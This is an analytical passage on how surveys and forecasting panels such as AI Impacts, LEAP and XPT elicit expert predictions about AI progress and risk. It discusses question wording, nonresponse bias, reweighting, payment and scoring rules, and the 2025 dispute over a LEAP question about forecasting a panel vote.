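In the 2023 survey, the even-odds date for full automation of labor was about 70 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. If respondents took the definitions literally, the two dates should be close together, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can do all the tasks that make up any occupation.

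Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, and 1,714 people answered the first and 774 the second. The two groups therefore had the same mix of opinions, motives and carelessness, apart from chance differences. If researchers had simply skewed their forecasts earlier or later, the forecasts for both milestones would have moved in the same direction, so the 70-year gap must come mainly from the questions themselves.

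Grace and colleagues do not know which feature of the questions led people to give later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they suggest several. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking of hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to.

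A second experiment varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability of reaching the milestone by each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For high-level machine intelligence, the forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years (2040) in the group that gave years and after 34 years (2057) in the group that gave probabilities.

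The two question formats may produce different dates because people without a settled view spread their answers over whatever scale they are given. One format asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone who cautiously answers 10%, 30% and 50% has given even odds that it will arrive within 40 years, perhaps without noticing. Grace and colleagues do not know which format gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines answers from two groups that were 17 years apart.

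That gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which drew much more attention. But the shift is probably real, because the organisers used the same wording in both years. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, a fall this large would happen by chance about one time in 10,000. Repeated surveys with unchanged questions can therefore show which way opinion is moving even when the dates are unreliable.

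Wording can have a far larger effect on estimates of rare events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), which criticises the wording of LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, mentions a 2023 study by the same institute in which a change of wording moved estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000. The respondents were college graduates, whose estimates of the risk from AI were much lower when they first saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues expect a smaller effect on AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but do not rule one out.

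LEAP's organisers try to avoid such problems by giving every question detailed resolution rules and background data, but this only partly solves them. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in schools because panellists had read it in opposite ways. On the Millennium Prize question, panellists with high forecasts tended to interpret "substantially assist" broadly and those with low forecasts interpreted it narrowly, so some of them may have disagreed more about the wording than about AI.

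Background data can also mislead respondents. Before forecasting the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, panellists saw a figure of 2% for the recent past. The researchers who had estimated 2% later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%, which is nine times the figure panellists saw but about 4.4 times the revised midpoint. It is unclear what the panel would have forecast if it had seen 4.1%.

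### Who agrees to answer

When Müller and Bostrom invited the 100 most-cited AI researchers to take their survey, they wrote that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Anyone who thought such dangers absurd could tell what the survey was about and ignore it. Müller and Bostrom tried to prevent this by asking people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile.

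AI Impacts, by contrast, keeps its invitation vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Few people left after seeing the questions. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of those who looked at the survey answered nothing, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished.

A low response rate does harm only if the people who decline think differently. The error in a survey's average is

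(1 − response rate) × (average of those who answer − average of those who don't)

If the people who answered in 2023 gave an average date of 2047, and the 85% who did not would have said 2057, the survey's date is 8.5 years too early. At the 4% response rate AI Impacts reports for a larger survey of AI researchers published in 2025, the same difference in opinion would make the date 9.6 years too early. Raising the response rate from 4% to 15% therefore removes only 1.1 years of the error by itself. Vague invitations and $50 payments are more useful if they attract people who don't much care about the subject, because this brings the two averages closer together.

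Organisers can partly check for nonresponse bias by comparing the people who answered with those who did not. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted 2,652 conference authors in 2019 and heard from 524 (20%). Men made up 91% of the people who answered and 89% of those who did not. The two groups were therefore similar in gender, but this is little evidence that they held similar opinions.

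In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that women were about two-thirds as likely to answer as researchers in general, and researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than other respondents did. They also saw a higher risk of extinction, with a median of 10% compared with 5% among people educated in Europe or North America. If they had answered at the same rate as other researchers, the survey would have shown somewhat earlier dates and more worry about risk. Critics usually suspect that the survey's dates are too early and that it overstates researchers' worry.

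Those critics mainly suspect that people worried about AI risk were more willing to take part. AI Impacts agrees this is probably true but argues it cannot explain the survey's best-known result, a median estimate of 5% for the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Its evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought.

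This comparison supports the survey's median well but its other figures less well. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while the sample changes considerably. The median among people who had thought about the subject a lot was 9%, so if they were overrepresented, the average and the share of respondents giving at least 10% would be too high. The comparison also cannot show what people who declined the invitation would have said.

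A sample of enthusiasts can give very different answers from the AI Impacts sample. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes people who chose to enter a forecasting survey, 73% of whom claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, compared with 2047 in the AI Impacts survey. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, while 38% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least 10%.

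AI progress between the two surveys must explain some of the difference in dates. It is less likely to explain the difference in pessimism, because the share of AI Impacts' respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023, even as their timelines shortened. The people who signed up to forecast AI were probably more worried to begin with.

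### How LEAP pays its panel

LEAP's organisers ask much more of experts than AI Impacts does. They send a survey of five or six questions roughly every month for at least three years, and ask for written reasons. They listed 4,013 candidates for the panel's four professional groups, of whom 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. The rest of the 339 experts presumably came by other routes, such as recommendations from people already invited. Policy researchers were about three times as likely to take part (11%) as industry staff (3.5%). The number of experts who finished a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, then by only 4% between the second and the third.

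Each panellist receives a fixed fee for every completed survey, and Murphy and colleagues recorded how long people spent:

| Group | Fee per survey | Median time | Fee per hour at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| Members of the public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 |

Superforecasters are paid half as much as experts but spend twice as long answering. Their written reasons exceeded 100 words 47% of the time, compared with 25% for experts. The fee seems to persuade people to take part, while how carefully they answer depends more on who they are. Many superforecasters presumably enjoy the work. The recorded times are probably too low for everyone, because the timer stops when a panellist leaves the page, even to look something up.

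Murphy and colleagues removed people who both averaged less than 15 minutes and wrote reasons averaging fewer than ten words. They required both signs because panellists who skip questions on which they have inside information also finish quickly. The rule excluded two experts and 35 members of the public. It catches only flagrant carelessness, and Jonas would have passed if he had added a sentence to each of his first guesses.

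On top of the fees, LEAP gives prizes for accuracy. The organisers score probabilities with the Brier score and single-number estimates by their squared error. For quantities such as a benchmark score, panellists usually give three figures: a median, a 25th percentile (the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below) and a 75th percentile. LEAP scores these with a quantile score. If *q* is the panellist's figure for the percentile *α*, written as a fraction, and *x* is the outcome, then the loss is

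*α*(*x* − *q*) if the outcome is above *q*, and (1 − *α*)(*q* − *x*) if it is below

For example, if a panellist gives 40 as her 25th percentile for a benchmark score, she loses 5 points if the score turns out to be 60 and 15 points if it turns out to be 20. Raising her answer *q* by one point lowers her loss by *α* when the outcome is above it and raises her loss by 1 − *α* when the outcome is below it. These effects balance when she thinks the chance of an outcome below *q* is *α*, so she minimizes her expected loss by reporting her real percentile.

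The organisers also designed the prizes so that answering a question never reduces anyone's chance of winning, which removes the incentive to skip hard questions. People who join late can still win, and their chance depends on how many questions they answer.

The prizes may still distort forecasts. In a footnote, Murphy and colleagues concede that large prizes for top performers can reward more extreme reports, as in Lichtendahl and Winkler's model. Many of LEAP's questions depend on the general speed of AI progress, so a panellist who wanted a top prize would have the same reason to give extreme forecasts as the entrants in the contest with ten linked questions. The size of the effect depends on how much the prizes matter to people who already receive $2,000 a year for taking part.

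Paying every panellist in proportion to accuracy would avoid this, but the budget would allow only small rewards. If all 339 experts answered twelve surveys a year, their fees alone would come to $678,000. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the project, which is less than the fees for that period, though LEAP also has another funder. If the organisers divided one survey's fee among five questions and paid it all according to the Brier score, Jonas's hour of reading would earn him about $3.

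LEAP also awards prizes for the best explanations that panellists write for their forecasts in each survey. Human and AI judges choose the winners by criteria that the organisers keep secret to prevent gaming. They can assess an explanation immediately, even on a question about 2040, but nobody can check it against an outcome. The prizes may tempt panellists to give forecasts that are easy to defend rather than ones they find more likely.

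### What reweighting can and cannot repair

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those LEAP first invited and 28% of those who responded. The movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of its members work on risks from AI. Staff at the leading AI labs made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. Invitees and respondents were more alike on other measures. For instance, the top-cited computer scientists who were invited averaged 148,000 citations, and those who responded averaged 120,000.

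The effective altruism label is deliberately broad. It covers anyone whose employer has received funding from the movement and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Murphy and colleagues treat the 14% as an upper bound.

They corrected for these differences by "raking", a standard method in opinion polling that adjusts respondents' weights for one characteristic at a time, repeating until the weighted sample matches the target on all of them. The characteristics LEAP uses include age, experience, gender, continent, education, effective altruism and work at a top lab. If effective altruism were the only characteristic, each respondent tied to it would have a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and everyone else 86/72, or about 1.2.

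The correction barely changed the results. Murphy and colleagues divided each change by the standard deviation of the experts' answers to that question. In every survey, at least half of the changes were at most 0.09 standard deviations in either direction, and the largest was 0.38. If the standard deviation is 25 percentage points, these are shifts of about two and ten points.

Reweighting changes the average little, largely because people tied to effective altruism were never more than about a quarter of the sample. If they gave some event a 40% chance on average and everyone else gave it 20%, the raw average would be 25.6% and the reweighted one 22.8%, a difference of less than three points. The result is therefore good evidence that this particular imbalance did not drive LEAP's headline figures, but it is not evidence that the people who answered were typical of those who did not.

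Reweighting fails when people who answer differ from people who don't in ways the organiser has not measured. Suppose half of the invited experts are enthusiasts who give an event a 40% chance and half are sceptics who give it 10%, so the true average is 25%. If 10% of the enthusiasts answer and only 5% of the sceptics do, the survey's average will be 30%. If the two groups have the same ages, degrees and employers, weighting by those characteristics won't bring the average back to 25%. Murphy and colleagues could measure ties to effective altruism because people publish their affiliations and funding, but researchers who think the whole subject is overblown usually belong to no movement that would identify them.

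Weighting can also give an unusual group more influence. Raising lab staff from 8% to 18% means counting each of them more than twice. If the few who answered were more worried about AI than the colleagues who declined, or more willing to talk, their views would count for more without being more typical.

An organiser also has to choose which population the results should represent. LEAP gives its four professional groups equal weight, although policy researchers were 16% of those invited and 34% of respondents. This is a reasonable choice, but a panel meant to represent everyone who works on AI would need different weights. Weighting also cannot fix careless answers or a distortion that the whole panel shares.

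### Experiments on accuracy pay

There is less experimental evidence on paying for accuracy than on paying for participation. Murphy and colleagues base their case for accuracy prizes on a 2021 study by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, in which forecasters paid under a proper scoring rule were more accurate than people without that incentive. By contrast, AI Impacts' experiment with $50 payments shows that a flat fee persuades more researchers to answer.

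The result of an accuracy experiment depends on how the organiser pays forecasters. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* describes a scheme in which researchers are paid to forecast the results of social science studies. Panellists receive $200 after six months and another $200 after twelve, when those in the top accuracy tier also get a $300 bonus. The bonus may persuade people to work harder, but because it rewards rank, it may also lead some to exaggerate their forecasts. A change in accuracy would reflect both effects. If the organisers compared the first six months with the second, practice and the different set of questions could also affect the result.

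Such an experiment is harder to interpret when the questions are about AI, because their outcomes are correlated. Suppose an organiser pays half a panel for accuracy and the other half a flat fee, and the half paid for accuracy forecasts faster progress. If AI then advances quickly, that half will score better on nearly every question. The organiser might conclude that paying for accuracy made people more careful, but it may only have led them to make bolder forecasts, which happened to be right that year. She would need questions on many unrelated subjects, or results from several years, to tell the difference.

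LEAP offers some indirect evidence on whether more careful answers would change the public's forecasts about AI. Murphy and colleagues had forecasting records for 832 members of its public panel from 24 earlier short-term questions, such as the temperature in May 2025 and the price of Meta's shares. They split these people into a more accurate and a less accurate group and compared their AI forecasts. The two groups did not differ significantly on half of the 68 forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. If accuracy on the earlier questions is a fair sign of care, then careless answers made the public's forecasts noisier without biasing them towards fast or slow progress.

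## Paying for answers to questions that resolve too late

If an organiser paid Jonas $100 × (1 − Brier score) straight away, his hour of reading would earn him $9 more on average. If the question is about 2040, he has to wait fourteen years for the money. At an interest rate of 5% a year, $9 in 2040 is worth about $4.50 today. For a question about 2100, the $9 is worth 24 cents today, and a researcher who is 40 now would have to live to 114 to collect it.

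The organiser could promise more. Jonas values his time at $200 an hour, so she would have to offer about $82,000 × (1 − Brier score) for one question about 2100. She could fund that promise by investing about $2,200 now, which is no more than the same incentive would cost her if she paid at once. But Jonas would have to trust that the fund will still exist and care about money that only his heirs can spend. Most people are also much less patient than a 5% interest rate implies. If Jonas discounts the future at 15% a year, even the 2040 payment is worth only $1.27 to him.

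Late payment also removes most of the penalty for misreporting. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.75 loses 25 cents on average if the organiser pays at once, but less than a cent in today's money if the organiser pays in 2100.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly may not matter much to policymakers, whose most important questions may take decades to resolve. One of their remedies is to ask about a cluster of early indicators, each closely linked to the long-run outcome but only loosely linked to the others. For a scenario in which AI disrupts white-collar work by 2040, they use warning signs that experts nominated in 2015. An organiser can pay for accuracy on such indicators within a few years, but still can't pay for careful thought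 about how they bear on 2040. Forecasters who agree on every indicator may disagree about that.

Their other remedy, called intersubjective scoring, is to score a forecaster against other people's answers instead of the outcome. She can then get her score within days, even on a question about 2100.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest intersubjective score pays people for matching the average answer. In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper contest of this kind. Readers picked the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. A reader who wanted to win would ignore her own taste and pick the faces she expected others to pick. Similarly, a forecaster who believes a disaster has a 10% chance but expects everyone else to say 2% would report 2%.

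*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes a way to score reports without waiting for the question to resolve, designed for product reviews and similar judgements. The method, peer prediction, turns each person's report into a forecast of what someone else will report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

Suppose Kate and Leo have each tested an unreleased AI model in private, and the organiser asks both whether they saw a warning sign. Everyone initially thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A tester sees a warning sign 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. If Kate saw one, the chance that Leo did too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If she did not, it is 32%. When Kate reports a warning sign, the organiser enters a 68% forecast on her behalf that Leo will report one, and when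 she reports none, a 32% forecast. If Kate did see a sign and Leo is honest, she expects a Brier loss of 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for denying it.

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but not the only one. If Leo always reports that he saw nothing, Kate does best to report the same whatever her test shows, and each of them loses only 0.10, less than half of what they lose by reporting honestly. The organiser also has to know the 68% and the 32% in advance. She might estimate such figures for product reviews from thousands of past ratings, but no one has comparable data on how experts' opinions about AI catastrophe are related.

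### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, removed the need for the organiser to know these figures. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. Let *x*ₖ be the share who actually give answer *k*, and let *g*ₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. If *y*ⱼ is her own prediction for answer *j*, then a respondent who chooses *k* scores

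ln(*x*ₖ/*g*ₖ) + *α* × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ)

and higher is better. The second part, to which the organiser gives some positive weight *α*, rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose an organiser asks experts whether AI is more likely than not to cause a catastrophe this century. Everyone initially thinks it equally likely that 40% of experts believe this or that only 10% do. Someone who believes it will take her own opinion as a small piece of evidence that the belief is widespread, and will predict that 34% of people say yes. Someone who doesn't believe it will predict 22%. If 40% then say yes, the scores are:

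| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave this answer | 40% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of the predictions | 26% | 73% |
| First part of the score | +0.42 | −0.20 |

People who said yes score higher even though they are in the minority. If Kate believes that catastrophe is likely, she expects the first part of her score to be +0.17 if she says yes and −0.12 if she says no, even though she thinks most people will say no. Someone who doesn't believe it expects +0.02 for an honest no and −0.33 for a false yes. Unlike a simple reward for agreement, the serum therefore doesn't penalize people for holding unpopular opinions.

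The proof assumes that there are many respondents, that they start with the same picture of how opinion might be divided, and that people who share an opinion draw the same conclusion from it about everyone else. AI experts are unlikely to meet the last two conditions. A safety researcher whose colleagues are all worried will overestimate how many other people are worried, and an economist whose colleagues find the subject silly will underestimate it. Publishing the results also weakens the method. Once everyone knows that 40% say yes, everyone predicts 40%, and the first part of the score is zero for every answer. A panel that repeats its questions and publishes its results each time would soon have this problem.

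### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a simpler method in a 2021 paper. The organiser randomly assigns forecasters with good track records to separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. Unlike peer prediction, the method does not require the organiser to know how people's answers are related. It also accepts probability forecasts, whereas the truth serum has respondents choose from a list.

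One study tested paying people to predict other forecasters' answers, using questions that would resolve so that the forecasts could be checked. These people were about as accurate as a group paid under a proper scoring rule, which beat a group with no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, two groups of forecasters estimated how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent, which no outcome can reveal directly, and arrived at very similar estimates.

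The first study is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder. It is weaker evidence that the method works for questions about 2100, because careful people tend to agree with one another and be roughly right on short-run questions. The second study shows only that the groups agreed, and groups that have read the same epidemiological models can agree on a wrong number.

The case for reciprocal scoring as a reward for honesty goes as follows:

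1. The people on the other team report what they believe.
2. They have much the same evidence as the forecaster, and they weigh it carefully.
3. She can't find out what they will say or agree on an answer with them.
4. So her best prediction of their median is her own best estimate of the truth, and she does best to work that out and report it.

The first premise assumes what the method is supposed to bring about. A forecaster who expects the other team to put 50% on everything to save time should do the same. Karger and colleagues accept in the 2022 report that the organiser needs rules under which honest effort is the only equilibrium, and they set out the game theory in an appendix. They want the rules to make lazy guessing and collusion impractical or unattractive. Lazy guessing is hard to prevent if a published forecast already exists. LEAP's organisers publish their panel's medians,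 so a forecaster who had to predict another team's answer to the same question could copy last year's figure and score quite well.

Collusion is easier to deter. Two friends on opposite teams could agree to answer zero every time, but random assignment makes it unlikely that any particular pair can help each other, and a few friends can't move a median far. The risk is greater among AI specialists because they often know one another.

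The second premise fails whenever a forecaster knows something that the other team does not. In the earlier example, a benchmark will reach 80, but a published trend line points to 60. Mina's own evidence points to 80, and she trusts the two sources equally, so her honest forecast is 70. The other team has read the trend line but has not seen her evidence. She expects their median to be about 65 if they report honestly, so she should report 65 to score best. If she thinks they have made the same adjustment, she should report 62.5. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, the whole panel ends up at 60, and every member gets an excellent score for repeating the trend line's error.

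An organiser can stop this slide after one step by first asking each person for an honest, unpaid forecast, then using those forecasts as the target for the other team. Pooling evidence within teams also helps. If ten people like Mina shared what they knew, and their private errors were independent, their honest forecast would be about 78 and their best prediction of the other team's forecast about 76.5. Reciprocal scoring rewards this sharing, unlike a Peer score, which made Dora keep quiet about the regulatory filing. Mina would even gain by sharing her evidence with the other team, but the rules against collusion prevent that.

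The 2022 report recommends treating intersubjective scores as imperfect proxies and trusting them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real outcomes. The first use it proposes is "shadowing", which pairs every long-run question with a second question about what the other team will say. If Mina says 70 and predicts that the other team will say 65, the organiser can pay promptly only for the 65, but also learns that she thinks she knows something the other team doesn't.

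### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

XPT, the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, was the first large attempt to use these ideas on AI. From June to October, experts and superforecasters made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then combined these into mixed teams, and finally showed each team another team's forecasts and arguments. They offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For the long-run questions, they asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

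*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Institute's report on the tournament, gives the median forecasts. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts.

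Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. This is mild evidence that participants reported their beliefs, since people who mainly wanted to fit in would have moved towards each other. It also suggests few of them found the other side's arguments persuasive, despite the prizes for persuasion. An organiser can award those prizes at once, but they reward whatever changes people's minds, and a vivid story about AI taking over may do that better than a careful estimate.

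The incentives for accuracy on these questions were necessarily tiny. Suppose an organiser paid $100 × (1 − Brier score) and already knew whether AI would cause extinction by 2100. A forecaster who believed 3% but reported 0.38% would expect to lose seven cents. If payment came in 2100, that loss would be worth a fifth of a cent today. Scoring her by squared error against the other group's median would not help, because she would also lose seven cents by reporting 0.38% when that median is 3%. Karger and colleagues warn that organisers need a scoring rule that rewards fine distinctions between very small probabilities, and they suggest that forecasters practise on probabilities below 1%.

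The eightfold gap on extinction could therefore reflect differences in beliefs, in habits with small numbers, or in ideas about which answer is respectable. The organisers also recruited the groups differently, finding experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, whose staff are likely to be more worried than other specialists. Both groups underestimated AI progress on the tournament's short-run questions, so their performance there does not settle which group to trust.

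The forecasts are also four years old and predate ChatGPT. LEAP's organisers asked about major risks again in May and June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that they often asked for a forecast under a particular scenario for AI progress. This helps show how much of the risk forecasters attribute to rapid progress, but it further weakens the incentive to forecast carefully, because an organiser can score a forecast that assumes rapid progress only if rapid progress happens. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected reward for care is a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

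### A forecast of a vote

Some questions about AI will be hard to score even when the date arrives, because people will disagree about the answer. LEAP's first survey included such a question, which described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best human workers, and no freelance software engineer can outperform it.

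Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the level of AI progress, rather than how likely each scenario was. In December 2030 the organisers will poll the panel, or a similar one if LEAP no longer exists, and score the forecasts against the vote. As in reciprocal scoring, panellists are predicting other people's opinions, but these are future opinions, so the forecasts cannot be scored until then.

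On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The first version of the report, in November 2025, presented the 23% as the average expert's probability that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard criticised this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. If an election model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the votes, that does not mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

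A fuller analysis came from titotal, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum and who separated three questions that the report had run together:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects the panel to pick "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her answer to the second question should then be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If she thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong either way, it should be about 28%. When the panel has the same chance of error *e* either way and her belief is *p*, her answer should be *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*), which is higher than her belief whenever the belief is below one half.

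LEAP's organisers had asked the third question, and the best answer to it depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that 51 members of a 57-person panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that 11 will. (The published example has 49 and 13, but its answers fit 51 and 11.) Under squared error, she should report the probability-weighted average, which is 0.23 × 51 + 0.77 × 11 = 20.2 people, or 35% of the panel. Under absolute error, she should report the more likely outcome, which is 11 people, or 19%.

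| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (best under absolute error) | 0.113 | 0.161 |
| 23% (her belief) | 0.103 | 0.181 |
| 35% (best under squared error) | 0.087 | 0.249 |

Her belief is not the best answer under either rule. LEAP uses squared error for questions like this, so a panellist who understood the scoring would have answered 35%.

If every expert had reasoned this way and expected the panel to vote as in the example, an average answer of 23% would mean they gave rapid progress only about a 5% chance. It would mean they gave it a 23% chance if they had all misread the question and stated their own beliefs. The published figure would be the same in both cases.

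Many panellists probably misread the question. Its full text runs to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and doesn't end with a reminder of what the organisers wanted. One superforecaster on the panel said in a forum comment that he had misread it. The report's footnote described the second question while its main text described the first, so the organisers had mixed them up too.

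Bouchard argued that forecasting a vote can't reveal a probability at all. If forecasters are asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted, someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should answer 100%, because the experts will all agree one way or the other. This is right if forecasts are scored by absolute error. Under squared error her best answer is 51%, and the forecast will match her belief exactly whenever everyone is certain to vote correctly. The LEAP question is a problem because nobody expects such a vote on AI progress. One of the report's authors mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened in 2025, while Bouchard thought it described something close to AGI.

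### The correction and the defence

The organisers had changed the report by early December 2025. It now gives 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. They made the same change to their announcement of the results.

They also defended the question, first arguing that they want to measure how accurate experts are and that a poll gives them something to score, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but it doesn't explain why they asked about nothing else. In the same survey, they asked how great AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on a scale of past technologies. They told panellists that they would never resolve this question because it was subjective, and offered ten prizes of $200 for thoughtful explanations.

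When they repeated that question nine months later, 74% of participants gave a forecast within one point of their first, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. So panellists do not seem to answer at random without a reward for accuracy. But this is only weak evidence of care, because most forecasts were near 8 on a scale from 5 to 10, so even a hasty second guess would often land within a point of the first.

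The second argument came from Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report. Karger argued that even if an expert will say that progress is rapid whatever happens, it is useful to have that expert predict what the other experts on the panel will say. This separates the expert's own view from the panel's and gives researchers a prediction they can reward for accuracy. In reply, titotal argued that one number can't separate the two views. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will judge it correctly, or may think that the panel will vote at random.

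More questions could separate an expert's belief about a scenario from her prediction of the panel's vote. The suggested replacement starts with a direct question about how likely each scenario is and adds others about how the panel will vote. An expert might say that the panel has a 36% chance of choosing "rapid", and that it would do so 90% of the time if progress were rapid and 20% of the time if not. Her implied probability of rapid progress is (0.36 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 23%. An organiser could compare this with her direct answer to check whether she understood the questions. The drawback is the extra work for panellists.

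The third defence was that the error did not affect the report's main findings, and this is largely right. The report claimed that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do. If panellists expected some colleagues to vote "rapid" by mistake, they thought rapid progress was less than 23% likely, which strengthens the claim. The error would matter more if they expected the panel to be reluctant to call progress rapid. If they thought only 60% would choose "rapid" when it was true, and nobody would when it was false, an answer of 23% would imply that they thought rapid progress was about 38% likely.

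Later surveys have handled the problem better. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same scenarios and told respondents to consider both how capable AI would be and how much experts might disagree about it. They also showed respondents the earlier panel's average answers, including 22.3% for rapid progress, which respondents could have copied to save time. Most experts didn't, and the experts' median for rapid progress was 10%. LEAP's experts gave a median of 20% in February 2026. The researchers suggest the difference may come from timing or the mix of respondents, since 57% of their experts were economists, compared with 23% of LEAP's.

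In the spring of 2026, LEAP's organisers asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panellists also gave the year in which they expected this to happen, assuming it happens at all, and the median was 2050. The wording removes the confusion between shares and probabilities, but the 2050 answer is easy to misread because it is conditional. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of such a vote by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%. If she also gave the panel's median of a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it happens at all, her overall probability would not reach 50% until about 2057.

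This question can resolve yes in any year but can't resolve no until 2100. By then, most of the panel would be people who have not yet been born, and today's experts would have to predict how those people would vote.

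## What resolved AI forecasts show about incentives

Many forecasts about AI have now resolved, and in most cases AI did better, or reached a milestone sooner, than the forecasters expected. Prizes, reputations and other stakes could have caused this, but so could honest misjudgment of the pace of progress. Nobody can tell a forecaster's motives from a forecast, so the practical approach is to work out what pattern each cause would produce and look for it.

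### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What the forecasts should look like | What should weaken the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for rank | Probabilities scattered towards 0 and 1, and ranges that are too narrow | Paying everyone in proportion to accuracy |
| Herding | Forecasts bunched around the consensus that move late and in small steps | Collecting answers before anyone sees the others |
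| Stakes outside the contest | Groups with different stakes lean in different directions | Asking people with nothing at stake |
| Honest error | The same miss under every pay scheme | Better information |

Honest forecasters can produce the first three patterns too, through overconfidence, shared reading or a choice of career that reflects what they already believed.

Prizes for rank can also make a whole group look too cautious. In the earlier contest with ten linked questions, the median forecast was 0 although everyone believed that fast progress had a 30% chance. A low median therefore doesn't prove that the forecasters expected slow progress. The best available test of whether rewards caused the misses is to compare groups who forecast similar things for different rewards. If the rewards were the cause, the groups' misses should differ.

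### The same miss under different pay

By the summer of 2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had resolved, all of them short-run questions of the kind that carried prizes for accuracy. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
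| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
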